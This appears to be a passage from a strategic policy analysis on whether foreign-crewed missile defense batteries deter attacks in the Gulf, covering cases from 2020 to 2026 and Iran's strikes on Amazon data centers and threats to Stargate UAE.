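In May 2020 the United States withdrew about 300 soldiers and two Patriot batteries that had been guarding Saudi oil facilities. The kingdom had flooded the oil market in early spring during a price war with Russia, which hurt American producers. In early April Trump reportedly warned Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman that Congress might pull American troops out unless production fell. The Saudis agreed to a cut before the batteries left, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo denied that the withdrawal was related to oil. More crews left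 in 2021, including the THAAD battery, although the Houthis were still firing missiles at the kingdom.

There was no other attack on the scale of Abqaiq while the crews were there or in the first few years after they left. The crews may have prevented a second attack in the months when one was most likely, but the absence of one after they left must have had other causes.

In January 2022 the Houthis fired missiles at Al Dhafra, an Emirati air base with about 2,000 Americans on it. American crews fired Patriots at the missiles while others on the base sheltered in bunkers, and nobody there died. The United States sent fighter jets and a destroyer to help the Emirates, but it did not attack the Houthis.

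### Fourteen missiles at Al Udeid

On June 23, 2025, the day after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the large American air base near Doha in Qatar. Iran had given advance notice, for which Trump later thanked it, and the Americans had moved most of their aircraft and people elsewhere before the attack. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 44 soldiers stayed behind to operate two Patriot batteries.

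Qatari Patriot crews fired alongside the Americans. Qatar counted 13 interceptions and one impact, while Iran claimed six hits. Neither Qatar nor the United States reported casualties. Trump called the attack "very weak," did not retaliate, and announced a ceasefire with Iran within hours.

The presence of thousands of American troops did not stop Iran from firing ballistic missiles at their base. Iran may have feared the consequences of killing them, though, since it warned them first and so gave up most of the damage it could have done. Because nobody died, the attack doesn't show whether the United States would have retaliated for the deaths of a crew.

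The interceptors alone could not have made Iran confident that nobody would die. If each of the 14 missiles had a 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 77 percent. If a missile that landed on a crowded base had an even chance of killing someone, the risk of at least one death would be about 51 percent. If most people had left and that chance fell to one in 20, the risk would be about 7 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Iran's warning did more than the Patriots to keep the attack from killing anyone.

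Iran had done much the same in January 2020, after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani. It warned the Iraqi government and then fired ballistic missiles at Ayn al-Asad, an Iraqi base with American troops. The base had no Patriots to intercept them. More than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries, but none died, and the United States did not retaliate. So Iran can limit an attack like this whether or not a Patriot crew is defending the base.

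After a warning, almost everyone leaves a base except its air defense crews. At Al Udeid, the rest of the garrison could leave, but the 44 soldiers had to stay to operate the American batteries. A missile crew is therefore a more reliable tripwire than most troops against a rival that warns before it fires, although a very small one.

An attack in Jordan in January 2024 is better evidence of how the United States responds when its troops are killed. Militias backed by Iran had attacked American troops in the region more than 160 times since October 2023, and the United States had occasionally struck back. Then a drone killed three Army reservists at Tower 22, a small base. Five days later the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The militias' attacks then fell off sharply, although the militia that American officials suspected had announced a pause before the strikes.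 The deaths clearly changed the scale of the response, but the United States did not strike Iran itself. One would expect such a short, limited reprisal if the public mainly wants revenge, as Musgrave and Ward's surveys suggest.

### American deaths in the war of 2026

The first known deaths of American air defense soldiers in an Iranian attack came in the war that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Iran fired at American bases across the region from the first day. By March 3 it had launched over 500 ballistic missiles and over 2,000 drones, according to American command figures in The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon identifies first U.S. soldiers killed in Iran war*.

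Ebrahimji and Elassar (2026), in *A teen, a fiancé and a ‘fearless’ father of 2*, counted 18 American deaths by late July. The dates and circumstances below also draw on the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military identifies 2 soldiers killed in Iranian attack on Jordan* (2026), and the details about the air defense soldiers come from ABC News' *Who were the 3 US soldiers killed in Iranian attacks* (2026).

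| Date of incident | What happened | Deaths | Air defense soldiers among the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drone strike on a building at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait | 6 | None; they belonged to a supply unit |
| March 1 | Attack on Prince Sultan Air Base, Saudi Arabia | 1 | None identified |
| Later in March | Crash of a refueling aircraft in Iraq | 6 | None |
| July 1 | Helicopter crash in the Arabian Sea | 1 | None |
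| July 17 | Missile and drone attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base, Jordan | 3 | 2 |
| July 19 | Detonation of a downed Iranian drone at Erbil, Iraq | 1 | 1 |

By October 19 the toll had risen to 21 dead and 865 injured, according to *Latest Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran* (Richardson, 2026).

The deadliest Iranian attack hit soldiers who did not work in air defense. Their building at Port Shuaiba had concrete blast walls but no fortified roof, and apparently no alarm sounded, an official told Reuters, as reported in The Spokesman-Review. Thousands of other American soldiers in the Gulf already served as a tripwire, and some were easier targets than a missile crew, which limits how much a crew can add to that tripwire.

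Two of the soldiers who died after the July 17 attack in Jordan came from air defense units. One was a lieutenant, and the other was a 19-year-old air and missile defense crewmember, a title that usually refers to soldiers who work on short-range weapons rather than Patriots. The American command said they were defending against ballistic missiles and drones. They were in Jordan for the mission against the Islamic State, so they aren't quite an example of a crew that a patron sends to protect the host country.

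#### The American response to the deaths

No separate reprisal stands out after any of these attacks. The United States was bombing Iran in March when the first soldiers died. CBS News' *Pentagon releases names of first U.S. service members killed in Iran war* reports that Trump warned more would probably die. In July the two countries were again fighting daily after a ceasefire collapsed. Iranian authorities said American strikes had killed at least 50 people in the three weeks before July 20.

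In early August Trump considered a massive attack that would have included Iranian energy infrastructure, according to Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*. The leaders of Saudi Arabia and Qatar urged him not to go ahead because they feared that Iran would retaliate against their oil and gas facilities. American officials said these pleas were a key reason he chose economic pressure instead. The report does not link the planned attack to the deaths in Jordan, but the two host states appealed for restraint less than a month after Iran had killed members of American air defense units.

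In Schelling's argument, the ally wants the rival to fear retaliation. A Gulf state also wants Iran to expect American bombing in response to an attack, but once attacked, it may want the United States to hold back from retaliating, because the next Iranian salvo could hit its refineries. If Iran expects the host to plead for restraint, it should consider American retaliation less likely.

Like the evidence from Turkey and Israel that spring, this shows little about whether a crew can deter a first strike, because the United States was already bombing Iran. Killing a crew could leave Iran worse off only if the United States then fought harder or longer than it otherwise would have.

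The war bears on Poast and Reiter's suggestion that deaths may lead the public to want to withdraw. The deaths, two dozen or fewer, had not driven the United States out of the war by the autumn. Trump said in March that meeting the families of the dead had given him no second thoughts. But the administration had chosen this war and had its own aims in it, which gave it reasons to continue. It might not have those reasons if Iran killed a crew guarding a country the United States hoped to protect without fighting.

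### Did American forces draw fire onto their hosts?

The Los Angeles Times wrote in July that American forces across the Middle East were making other nations targets of Iran. Iran has made a similar claim, saying that it was attacking American interests and bases and that any country that let others use its territory against Iran was a legitimate target. According to *Iran Targets US Patriot Systems And Drone, Missile Launchers*, a report by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah, Iran's foreign ministry said in November that it respected its neighbors' sovereignty and urged them to stop "aggressors" from using their land.

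Iran's choice of targets partly supports the claim. Iran repeatedly attacked bases in Kuwait and Bahrain, two small countries with large American garrisons. It attacked Kuwait on the first day, even though the Kuwaiti government was formally neutral, and it had little other reason to fire at Kuwait so often. Turkey, which also hosted American forces but did not let them join the bombing from its territory, faced only four missiles in the spring.

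But Iranian weapons also landed on airports, hotels, homes, energy plants and data centers. Iranian drones targeted the Ras Tanura refinery, Saudi Arabia's largest, on March 2, and debris started a small fire. Refineries matter to the world economy whether or not Americans guard them, and Iran could hope that damage to Gulf oil would make Washington stop. If Iran attacked Abqaiq in 2019, as the United States said, it was willing to hit Saudi oil when few American troops were in the kingdom.

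American bases probably explain much of Iran's fire on Kuwait and Bahrain, but less of its fire on Saudi and Emirati industry. An interceptor battery draws less fire than the aircraft and launchers beside it, at least while Iran is mainly trying to stop attacks on itself. That distinction weakened in November 2026, when Iran began to publicize attacks on Patriot batteries.

Iran's army said on November 18 that its drones had struck Patriot systems, along with American drone and missile launchers, at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. Kuwait reported only that its defenses were engaging hostile drones, according to Shafaq News' *Iran targets US Patriot systems, launch sites in Kuwait* (2026), and no damage was documented at that point. On November 22 Iranian media claimed that missiles and drones had destroyed two Patriot radars in Bahrain. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the claim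 in *Iran Destroys Two US Patriot Radars in Bahrain* (2026), but there is no independent confirmation.

Iran chose to boast of attacking American missile crews, though its claims may be exaggerated. It evidently did not see their presence as a reason to aim elsewhere, or to deny responsibility as it had in Turkey. By then Iran had been at war with the United States for almost nine months.

A host state therefore has to consider what other military operations it will support along with the crew. A battery that guards a base used for bombing Iran may stop fewer missiles than the base attracts. A battery beside an oil terminal, with no American strike forces nearby, should attract fewer missiles. But if the host also opens its airspace to American bombers, Iran may not care much where the battery is.

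### A secret Israeli crew in the Emirates

During the war, Israel sent the United Arab Emirates an Iron Dome battery and several dozen soldiers to operate it. Israel developed Iron Dome mainly against short-range rockets, but it can also shoot down drones and cruise missiles. The deployment did not become public until April 2026.

Several dozen soldiers can defend a site as well in secret as in public, and they can also reassure the host government, which knows they are there. The Emirati leadership had good reason to value the deployment, because Israel was under Iranian fire at the time and was giving up interceptors it might have needed at home. But if Tehran did not know the Israeli soldiers were there, the risk of killing them could not have deterred it from firing.

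Iranian intelligence may have detected the battery anyway, as Israel detected the disguised Soviet crews in Egypt. Even then, hiding the crew from the Israeli public would have weakened Israel's commitment, as secrecy weakened Moscow's. An Israeli promise to retaliate would have added very little, since Israel was already bombing Iran.

Both governments had plausible reasons for keeping quiet. The Emirates established diplomatic relations with Israel only in 2020, and Israeli troops there could have embarrassed the Emirati government in the Arab world and given Iran another excuse to attack. A crew has to be visible to deter anyone, and some hosts might refuse a visible crew for the same reasons.

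The disclosure may have slightly changed how Iran regards other batteries, since if one Gulf state secretly hosted a foreign crew, others might too. In the earlier figures, p is 0.1 for a host-crewed battery and 0.2 for a patron-crewed one, so a rival that suspects a secret patron crew with probability s would estimate p at 0.1 + 0.1s. With d at 0.6, p had to reach a little over 0.13 to deter the strike. That would require s to be at least one in three, and one disclosed case is unlikely to make Iran that suspicious.

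### Batteries for an oil site and a gas site

In September 2026 the United States sent one Patriot battery to guard an oil facility in Saudi Arabia and another to guard a natural gas facility in Qatar. Ravid first reported the deployments on October 2, citing two American officials and a regional source. The sources did not name either site, and the American command for the region declined to comment. These deployments are the closest American precedent since 2020 for stationing a crew beside a commercial site, such as a data center, rather than a base or a city.

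The batteries were mainly meant to reassure the hosts. Trump was considering resuming the bombing of Iran, and Washington wanted to convince the Saudis and Qataris that it would protect their energy industries if he did. In return, it wanted access to Saudi airspace, which American aircraft would need. The Saudis were unlikely to grant it if they thought their oil facilities were exposed.

The earlier model of a host's decision to attack can be adapted to this bargain. Suppose that Iran, if nothing stopped it, would respond to an American attack by doing 100 units of damage to a Gulf state. The state's own defenses prevent 60 of those, and 20 of the remaining 40 fall on one very large gas plant. If refusing to cooperate with Washington would do the state 35 units of harm, it refuses. An American battery that halves the remaining damage at the plant lowers the total to 30, and the state now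 agrees. A battery that covers only one site can therefore change the decision if the site is valuable enough.

In this example the battery makes an American attack on Iran more likely. That makes Iran harder to deter, because a threat of retaliation works only if the rival expects to be left alone when it holds back. Iran learned about the batteries from a report that also described aircraft carriers and Marines heading to the region. It could reasonably see the crews as preparation for an attack, and might then have more reason to strike the energy sites early.

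The crews also did little to define what the United States was promising. In an executive order from the autumn of 2025, Trump had already said he would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. The order allows for a military response "if necessary," which leaves the United States about as much discretion as NATO's Article 5. Washington could have narrowed that discretion by publicly naming the gas site and stating how it would respond to an attack there. Instead, it released the news through anonymous officials, who talked about protection but didn't mention punishment.

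France handled a similar deployment more openly. On September 24 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would send soldiers, radars and defense systems to protect Yanbu, the Saudi oil port on the Red Sea, according to Al-Ahed News' *France Deploys Troops, Air Defenses to KSA*. Reuters' *France to send military to protect Saudi Arabia* (2026) also reported the announcement. Macron also said that the French would not join the fighting, so the Houthis knew where the troops would be and had been told not to expect them to retaliate.

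### Batteries from Korea and too few interceptors

The two batteries came from other American regional commands. Earlier in the war the United States had moved air defenses from South Korea to the Middle East, as it had in 2025. A crew can pack up in an hour, but such a move takes longer. The American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2025 that moving one Patriot battalion had taken 73 flights by large transport aircraft.

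South Korea still has a defense treaty and tens of thousands of American soldiers, so losing a few batteries hardly puts the whole commitment in doubt. But Seoul and Pyongyang can see from the transfers where Washington thinks the need is greatest. A Gulf state can infer that the United States could just as readily take a battery away from a gas plant if a crisis began in Asia.

Interceptors are even scarcer. Fakti.bg's *US sends two more Patriot batteries to Middle East* reports that the Congressional Research Service cited a Wall Street Journal estimate that American forces had used about 1,700 Patriot interceptors in 2026. Zee News' *US exits Iraq, rushes Patriot missiles to Saudi, Qatar energy sites* reports that CSIS, a Washington research institute, estimated in July that fewer than 1,000 remained. The Pentagon called claims that ammunition was running out "completely false," but it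 has not published detailed figures.

An even split of 1,000 interceptors among 15 battalions of four batteries each would give every battery fewer than 17, about as many as one launcher can hold. Crews often fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, so 17 would be enough for eight missiles. The Army can concentrate its stock where it expects an attack, but only by leaving other batteries with less. The Army signed a $4.7 billion contract in April to speed up production of the newest type. At the 2025 rate of roughly 600 a year, replacing 1,700 would take nearly three years.

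Sending a battery is a promise to stop a limited number of missiles, and a rival can try to exhaust its interceptors. The patron must then decide whether the site is worth another shipment. CSIS warned that low stocks could force American forces to take more risks in choosing what to intercept. The host does not control those choices. An American crew with 16 interceptors left might fire at everything heading for a refinery, or it might save some to protect its own barracks.

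A shortage of interceptors could also make the patron more willing to retaliate, since destroying launchers reduces the number of interceptors it needs. But the Saudis and Qataris had wanted the batteries because they feared how Iran would respond to an American attack.

### Attacks on Saudi energy since September

The American battery in Saudi Arabia arrived during a second war. Yemen's long-frozen civil war had resumed in July, and the Houthis were firing at Saudi airports and oil facilities. A drone attack on the Shaybah oilfield killed two people on October 21. The Houthis claimed a ballistic missile strike on the Ras Tanura complex on October 27 and strikes on a pipeline pumping station and a Yanbu oil facility on November 12. On November 25 they said they had set the Ras Tanura refinery on fire. According to The National, the Saudi-led coalition said only that it had shot down four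 drones there, but footage appeared to show smoke.

Nobody has disclosed which site the American battery guards, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these attacks was aimed at it. Ras Tanura, Abqaiq and Yanbu are all obvious candidates. There is also no public evidence of whether the Houthis know the location. If they do, their choice of targets would be useful evidence of whether a crew deters them. Otherwise, they may have attacked or avoided, by chance, the one place where Americans could die.

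Al-Ahed News reported that Mohammed bin Salman asked Trump in September to strike the Houthis and that Trump refused. The United States gave the Saudis intelligence and help with targeting. Ynetnews' *Two killed in drone attack on Saudi Shaybah oilfield; production unaffected* reported that in late October it was still avoiding direct intervention. So the United States had a crew guarding one Saudi oil facility while it declined to retaliate for attacks on others, and the Houthis had little reason to think that the crew signaled a wider promise to defend Saudi oil.

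The United States might still retaliate if the Houthis killed members of the crew, as it did after the attack on Tower 22. The prospect of retaliation would protect the soldiers and perhaps the single facility they guard, but the Houthis could keep attacking dozens of other targets in Saudi Arabia without risking it.

European governments drew similar limits. France had begun its deployment by mid-October, according to UA.News' *France begins deploying military assets in Saudi Arabia*, and Britain sent fighters to shoot down missiles and drones. A Greek crew had been operating a Patriot battery at Yanbu since 2021, and in September it intercepted a ballistic missile and a drone in the area. An attack that month also hit an Italian fighter at an air base in Taif but injured none of the Italian personnel serving there. Neither Greece nor Italy is known to have retaliated.

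The Greek battery had by then served openly beside a commercial port for about five years, far longer than the new American batteries. The Houthis still fired at Yanbu, and they claimed to have hit it again in November, after the French deployment had begun. Greece and France added interceptors but gave the Houthis little reason to fear a retaliatory attack.

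## Iran's attacks on data centers in 2026 and the response

Foreign crews defended the port of Yanbu, while Amazon's data centers in the Gulf relied on guards, fences, cameras and alarms. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran’s revenge* that these are meant to keep out intruders, not stop missiles. Iranian drones hit the data centers in the first days of the war, and six months later Amazon gave up on restoring part of what the centers had held.

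### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centers within 100 kilometers of each other. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. AWS has a region in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain.

On March 1, the day after the war began, AWS reported that "objects" had struck an Emirati data center and caused sparks and a fire, according to 404 Media. The Stack counted nearly 36 hours between AWS's first report of trouble and its statement that the objects were drones.

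| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported event | What Amazon has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | UAE | Drones struck two facilities | Confirmed |
| March 2 | Bahrain | A drone landed near a facility and damaged it | Confirmed |
| Around March 24 | Bahrain | More drone activity, and trouble in a second zone | Says it lost the second zone in April |
| April 1 | Bahrain | Fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack | Has not tied its losses to this attack |
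| July | Bahrain | Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the site with missiles | No confirmation by July 22 |

Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces notices in which Amazon described structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The strikes badly impaired two of the three Emirati zones and one zone in Bahrain.

The later attacks in Bahrain are harder to reconstruct. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by one of Amazon's customers, records trouble in a second Bahraini zone by March 24. On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. The ministry did not name the company, but Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which a person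 familiar with the situation said Amazon's cloud operations had been damaged. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the building was the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages AWS systems there.

In July the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data center in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. Amazon's whole Bahrain region had been out of service since the spring, so even a successful attack would have disrupted little more. The Guards may have wanted mainly to show that they had answered the strikes on Darkhovin.

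### How long the damage lasted

On March 2 Amazon expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. By that evening it was warning of a prolonged recovery, and on April 30 it said that restoring normal operations would take several months. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that on September 15 Amazon announced it could not restore the data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Amazon is replacing equipment in the Emirates and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

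The first outages interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps, but most of the data centers' customers restored their services elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems overnight, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026).

The same Czech article summarizes an internal Amazon damage assessment that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit Dubai building, 14 racks of servers were out of action and the strike had affected another five. Water had got in and the cooling had failed. The assessment describes the hit on a second building as indirect, which does not quite match Amazon's public statement that drones had directly struck two facilities. If the figures are right, the drones knocked out far more computing by damaging the building around the servers than by destroying servers.

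Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of a data center's chillers can take it fully offline. An attacker therefore does not need to hit the server halls, and an air defense battery that stops most of a salvo may still fail to keep the site running.

### Did the Bahrain site serve the American military?

Fars, an Iranian news agency, said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility because such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. The Guards also claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

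Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military runs some of its computing on AWS. Several news organizations reported that the military had used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Claude runs on AWS, but AWS has 39 regions worldwide, and nobody has publicly shown that any of this work ran in Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and Kahn reported that it was not known whether the attacks had affected American military computing.

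It is more likely that Iran hit the data centers on purpose than that it knew what was running inside them. Amazon keeps its zones physically apart, so a single stray salvo is unlikely to have damaged two Emirati zones. The drone in Bahrain landed near its presumed target, which fits either a deliberate attack or an accident.

### Eighteen companies and a map

On March 31 the Guards published the names of 18 companies they said they would treat as legitimate targets. They accused American technology and AI firms of helping to design and track assassinations in Iran. IntelliNews lists all 18, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and Boeing. Most are American, but the list also includes G42, an Emirati AI company. "From now on, for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed," the Guards wrote, as quoted by Quartz. They said attacks could begin after 8 p.m. Tehran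 time on April 1. According to TechSpot (2026), they also told employees to leave their workplaces and everyone within one kilometer to find somewhere safe.

The fire in Bahrain on April 1 is weak evidence that Iran was carrying out this particular threat, although press reports linked the two. Amazon is not among the 18 companies IntelliNews names. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), another customer's log, already described the Bahrain region as not operational about half an hour before the deadline. Iran may have struck early, or the damage may date from the week before.

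In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion, is the first phase of a planned campus near Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. In October G42's data center division still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

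The video showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, the air base where American crews fired Patriots at Houthi missiles in 2022. American troops are still there, and the base came under attack again in 2026.

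Iranian officials have continued to make threats. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that he said were aiding invasions. He was threatening the host states as well as the American firms.

So far the threats have raised the cost of building in the Gulf without stopping it. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects had continued without broad stoppages, though insurance costs had risen sharply and some developers' boards had become warier of new commitments. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried to frighten investors but failed because Gulf governments supply much of the capital and can wait decades for a return. He wrote in May, before Reuters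 reported that the Emirates was redesigning the campus.

If Iran wants to frighten investors, interceptors will reduce the damage from a strike more than they reduce Iran's gain from it. A missile that a crew shoots down over a data center campus does no damage, but it may still worry an insurer.

### The American response

As in Turkey, a separate reprisal would have been hard to distinguish from the bombing of Iran already under way, but American officials could still have said publicly how they viewed the attacks on Amazon. Chan, Kahn and Haranas mention no serving official who described these as attacks on the United States, promised to retaliate or offered to guard the sites. Their accounts are mainly business and technology reports, so they may have left out an official statement. Officials may also have given the companies or the host governments private assurances.

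Chris McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. He told the Guardian that if the United States was going to commit further to the Middle East, "maybe it means missile defense on data centers," but he did not say who should provide it.

In July, in its best-documented step since the strikes, the Trump administration announced rules that let G42 and American companies in the Emirates obtain advanced AI chips without export licenses. The rules will probably put more American technology within range of Iranian missiles. This may eventually give Washington a stronger reason to defend the sites, but the rules do not commit it to doing so. Winter-Levy, who already opposed building American AI data centers in the Gulf before the war, thinks they make the United States too dependent on other countries.

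The attacks on Amazon also partly tested whether American ownership protects a site. Iran struck property belonging to one of the largest American companies, boasted about it, and then threatened 17 other firms along with G42. American ownership evidently did not deter it. But Iran was at war with the United States, and Amazon's notices mention no deaths. Ownership might have counted for more in peacetime, or if the strikes had killed American engineers.

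### How the Emirates is redesigning the campus

The Emirates originally planned to put all five gigawatts on one site of 26 square kilometers. According to the Reuters report, officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran's first attacks and now expect to spread most of the capacity across the country. Stargate UAE would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to approving a new plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under review.

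Officials are considering several kinds of protection:

- putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains;
- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment;
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling.

Iranian outlets have exaggerated the changes. ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* (2026) reported that the five-gigawatt project had been completely suspended, which contradicts Reuters and G42. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) describes the new design more accurately, but presents the redesign as a consequence of building next to an American base.

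Each of these measures has a drawback. An American bunker developer quoted in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, says that building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground, and takes over three years. Dispersing the computers makes them less useful for training large AI models, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and, according to Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, moving them farther apart slows these exchanges.

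Dispersal also makes the sites harder to defend with batteries. A Patriot battery that protects everything within 15 kilometers could cover a 26-square-kilometer campus. On the earlier figures, attacking the campus would be worth 100 to Iran without a battery and 40 with one. If the Emirates instead split the campus into five equal sites, too far apart for one battery to cover more than one, an Iran able to attack only one site would pick an undefended one and gain 20. If it had enough missiles to attack all five, it would gain 20 from each of the four undefended sites and 8 from the defended one, 88 in total.

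So dispersal without more batteries helps against a small attack but can make things worse against a large one, and Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones in the spring. Defending all five sites would take five batteries and bring Iran's gain from a large attack back down to 40. At about $450 million each, the batteries would cost $2.25 billion, which is affordable beside a $30 billion first phase. But if American soldiers operated them, the Army would have to give up one in twelve of its Patriot batteries.

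The alternative is to rely on the national air defenses. Soliman calculates that these prevented impacts from about 93 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95 percent of its drones between the start of the war and May 6, and concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible." But these rates are averages over a whole region. If 20 drones flew at one campus and each had a 5 percent chance of getting through, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one did. Amazon's experience suggests that a single drone could stop work there for months.

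### Who would operate the defenses

Reuters' sources did not say whose soldiers would operate the interceptors. G42 and Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, have announced plans to harden their sites, but according to EnterpriseAM neither has given specifics. Soliman expects that the Gulf states would probably have to buy more air defense systems to guard data centers individually. The host state would normally crew the systems it bought. He also proposes that the Gulf states make defense arrangements with the United States giving data centers the same priority as energy facilities. Such an arrangement could consist of warning data and interceptor sales, without any American crews. In May he wrote that it was not yet clear which combination the governments would choose.

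As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have assigned an air defense battery crewed by a protecting power's troops to a data center. The American batteries that Ravid reported in October guard energy facilities in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A secret deployment is possible, since Israel's Iron Dome crew in the Emirates did not become public until April.

As in Poland in 2025, shooting down cheap drones like those that hit Amazon would be a poor use of Patriot interceptors. Guns, jammers and short-range interceptors are better suited to the job, but they have to be close to what they protect. Unlike a Patriot crew, an Iron Dome or counter-drone crew might therefore have to live on the data center's campus, where an attack on the chillers could kill some of them.

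Stargate UAE may have an American air defense crew nearby even without a battery of its own. Stan (2026) writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that Iran's map showed the site right next to Al Dhafra. If the map is accurate, a Patriot battery at the base could probably cover the campus too, and its crew might fire at a missile heading there even if the United States had never announced that it would defend the site.

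## How Iran, China and Russia would read a patron-crewed battery at a compute site

No rival has yet had to decide whether to attack a data center with a patron's missile crew beside it, so how Iran, China or Russia would react can only be inferred from cases involving air bases, oil plants and cities. Nobody seems to have argued at length in public for or against guarding an ally's data centers with American troops. Chris McGuire raised the idea of missile defense for data centers without saying who should provide it, and Soliman wants them to have the same priority as energy facilities. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Marks asks whether the Gulf states' own air defenses cover data centers or exclude them as ordinary commercial property.

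The closest debate is about American bases in the Gulf. Gause (2026), in *American Bases in the Gulf*, argues that American protection, with a few exceptions, deterred attacks on the Gulf monarchies for about thirty years. He thinks it failed in 2026 because Washington gave up on deterrence and went to war to overthrow or disarm the Iranian government, and that Iran would have fired at any Gulf state that cooperated with the United States, with or without a base. Krieg (2026), in *War on Iran*, argues that the bases made their hosts targets. Gause's argument implies that an American crew at a data center might deter Iran as long as Washington was not attacking Iran, while Krieg's implies that the crew would give Iran another reason to fire at the campus.

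Stargate UAE is the natural example, because Iran has threatened it by name and American troops are already close by.

### Whether an attack would endanger the crew

If the planned 26-square-kilometer campus were square, each side would be about 5 kilometers long. Even a crew living there could be several kilometers away when a missile hit the cooling plant, unless the crew operated short-range weapons that have to stay close to the buildings.

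If Iran gave a warning like the one the Revolutionary Guards issued before their April deadline, the engineers would leave, but the battery's crew would have to stay, as the crew at Al Udeid did. Iran would have to aim elsewhere to avoid killing the soldiers.

### What the United States would lose

If the crew is unharmed, the chance of retaliation depends mainly on how much the patron cares about the site itself. The United States has a lot at stake at Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The first 200 megawatts could amount to roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters figure cited in Thubron's *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for such chips. The Emirates might regret that bargain if Washington let the campus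 be destroyed. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) compares such data halls to military bases in strategic importance. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls the Gulf states increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion because they have cheap energy, while American projects struggle to get permits and grid connections.

But G42, an Emirati company, leads the project, and many of the users will be Emirati. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. American companies can also run their work elsewhere. The International Energy Agency expects the United States to account for about half of the global data center market by 2030, according to Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*. A company can order new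 chips and build somewhere else, so a compute site can be replaced in a way that West Berlin could not.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, American voters favored restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). When an Iranian official threatened American data centers in the Gulf later that month, some social media users jokingly suggested that he hit the ones in their own towns instead. The Senate, however, has passed a bill that would make data centers easier to build, according to *The case for data centers* (Pfeiffer, Larson and Yu, 2026).

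None of this measures whether Americans would support retaliation. People who worry about their electricity bills may not object to a data center in Abu Dhabi, but a president would probably struggle to persuade them to go to war over it. The deaths of American soldiers there would change the case for war. A crew could therefore raise support for retaliation more at a data center than at a place Americans already want to defend, although the surveys suggest that deaths have a modest effect.

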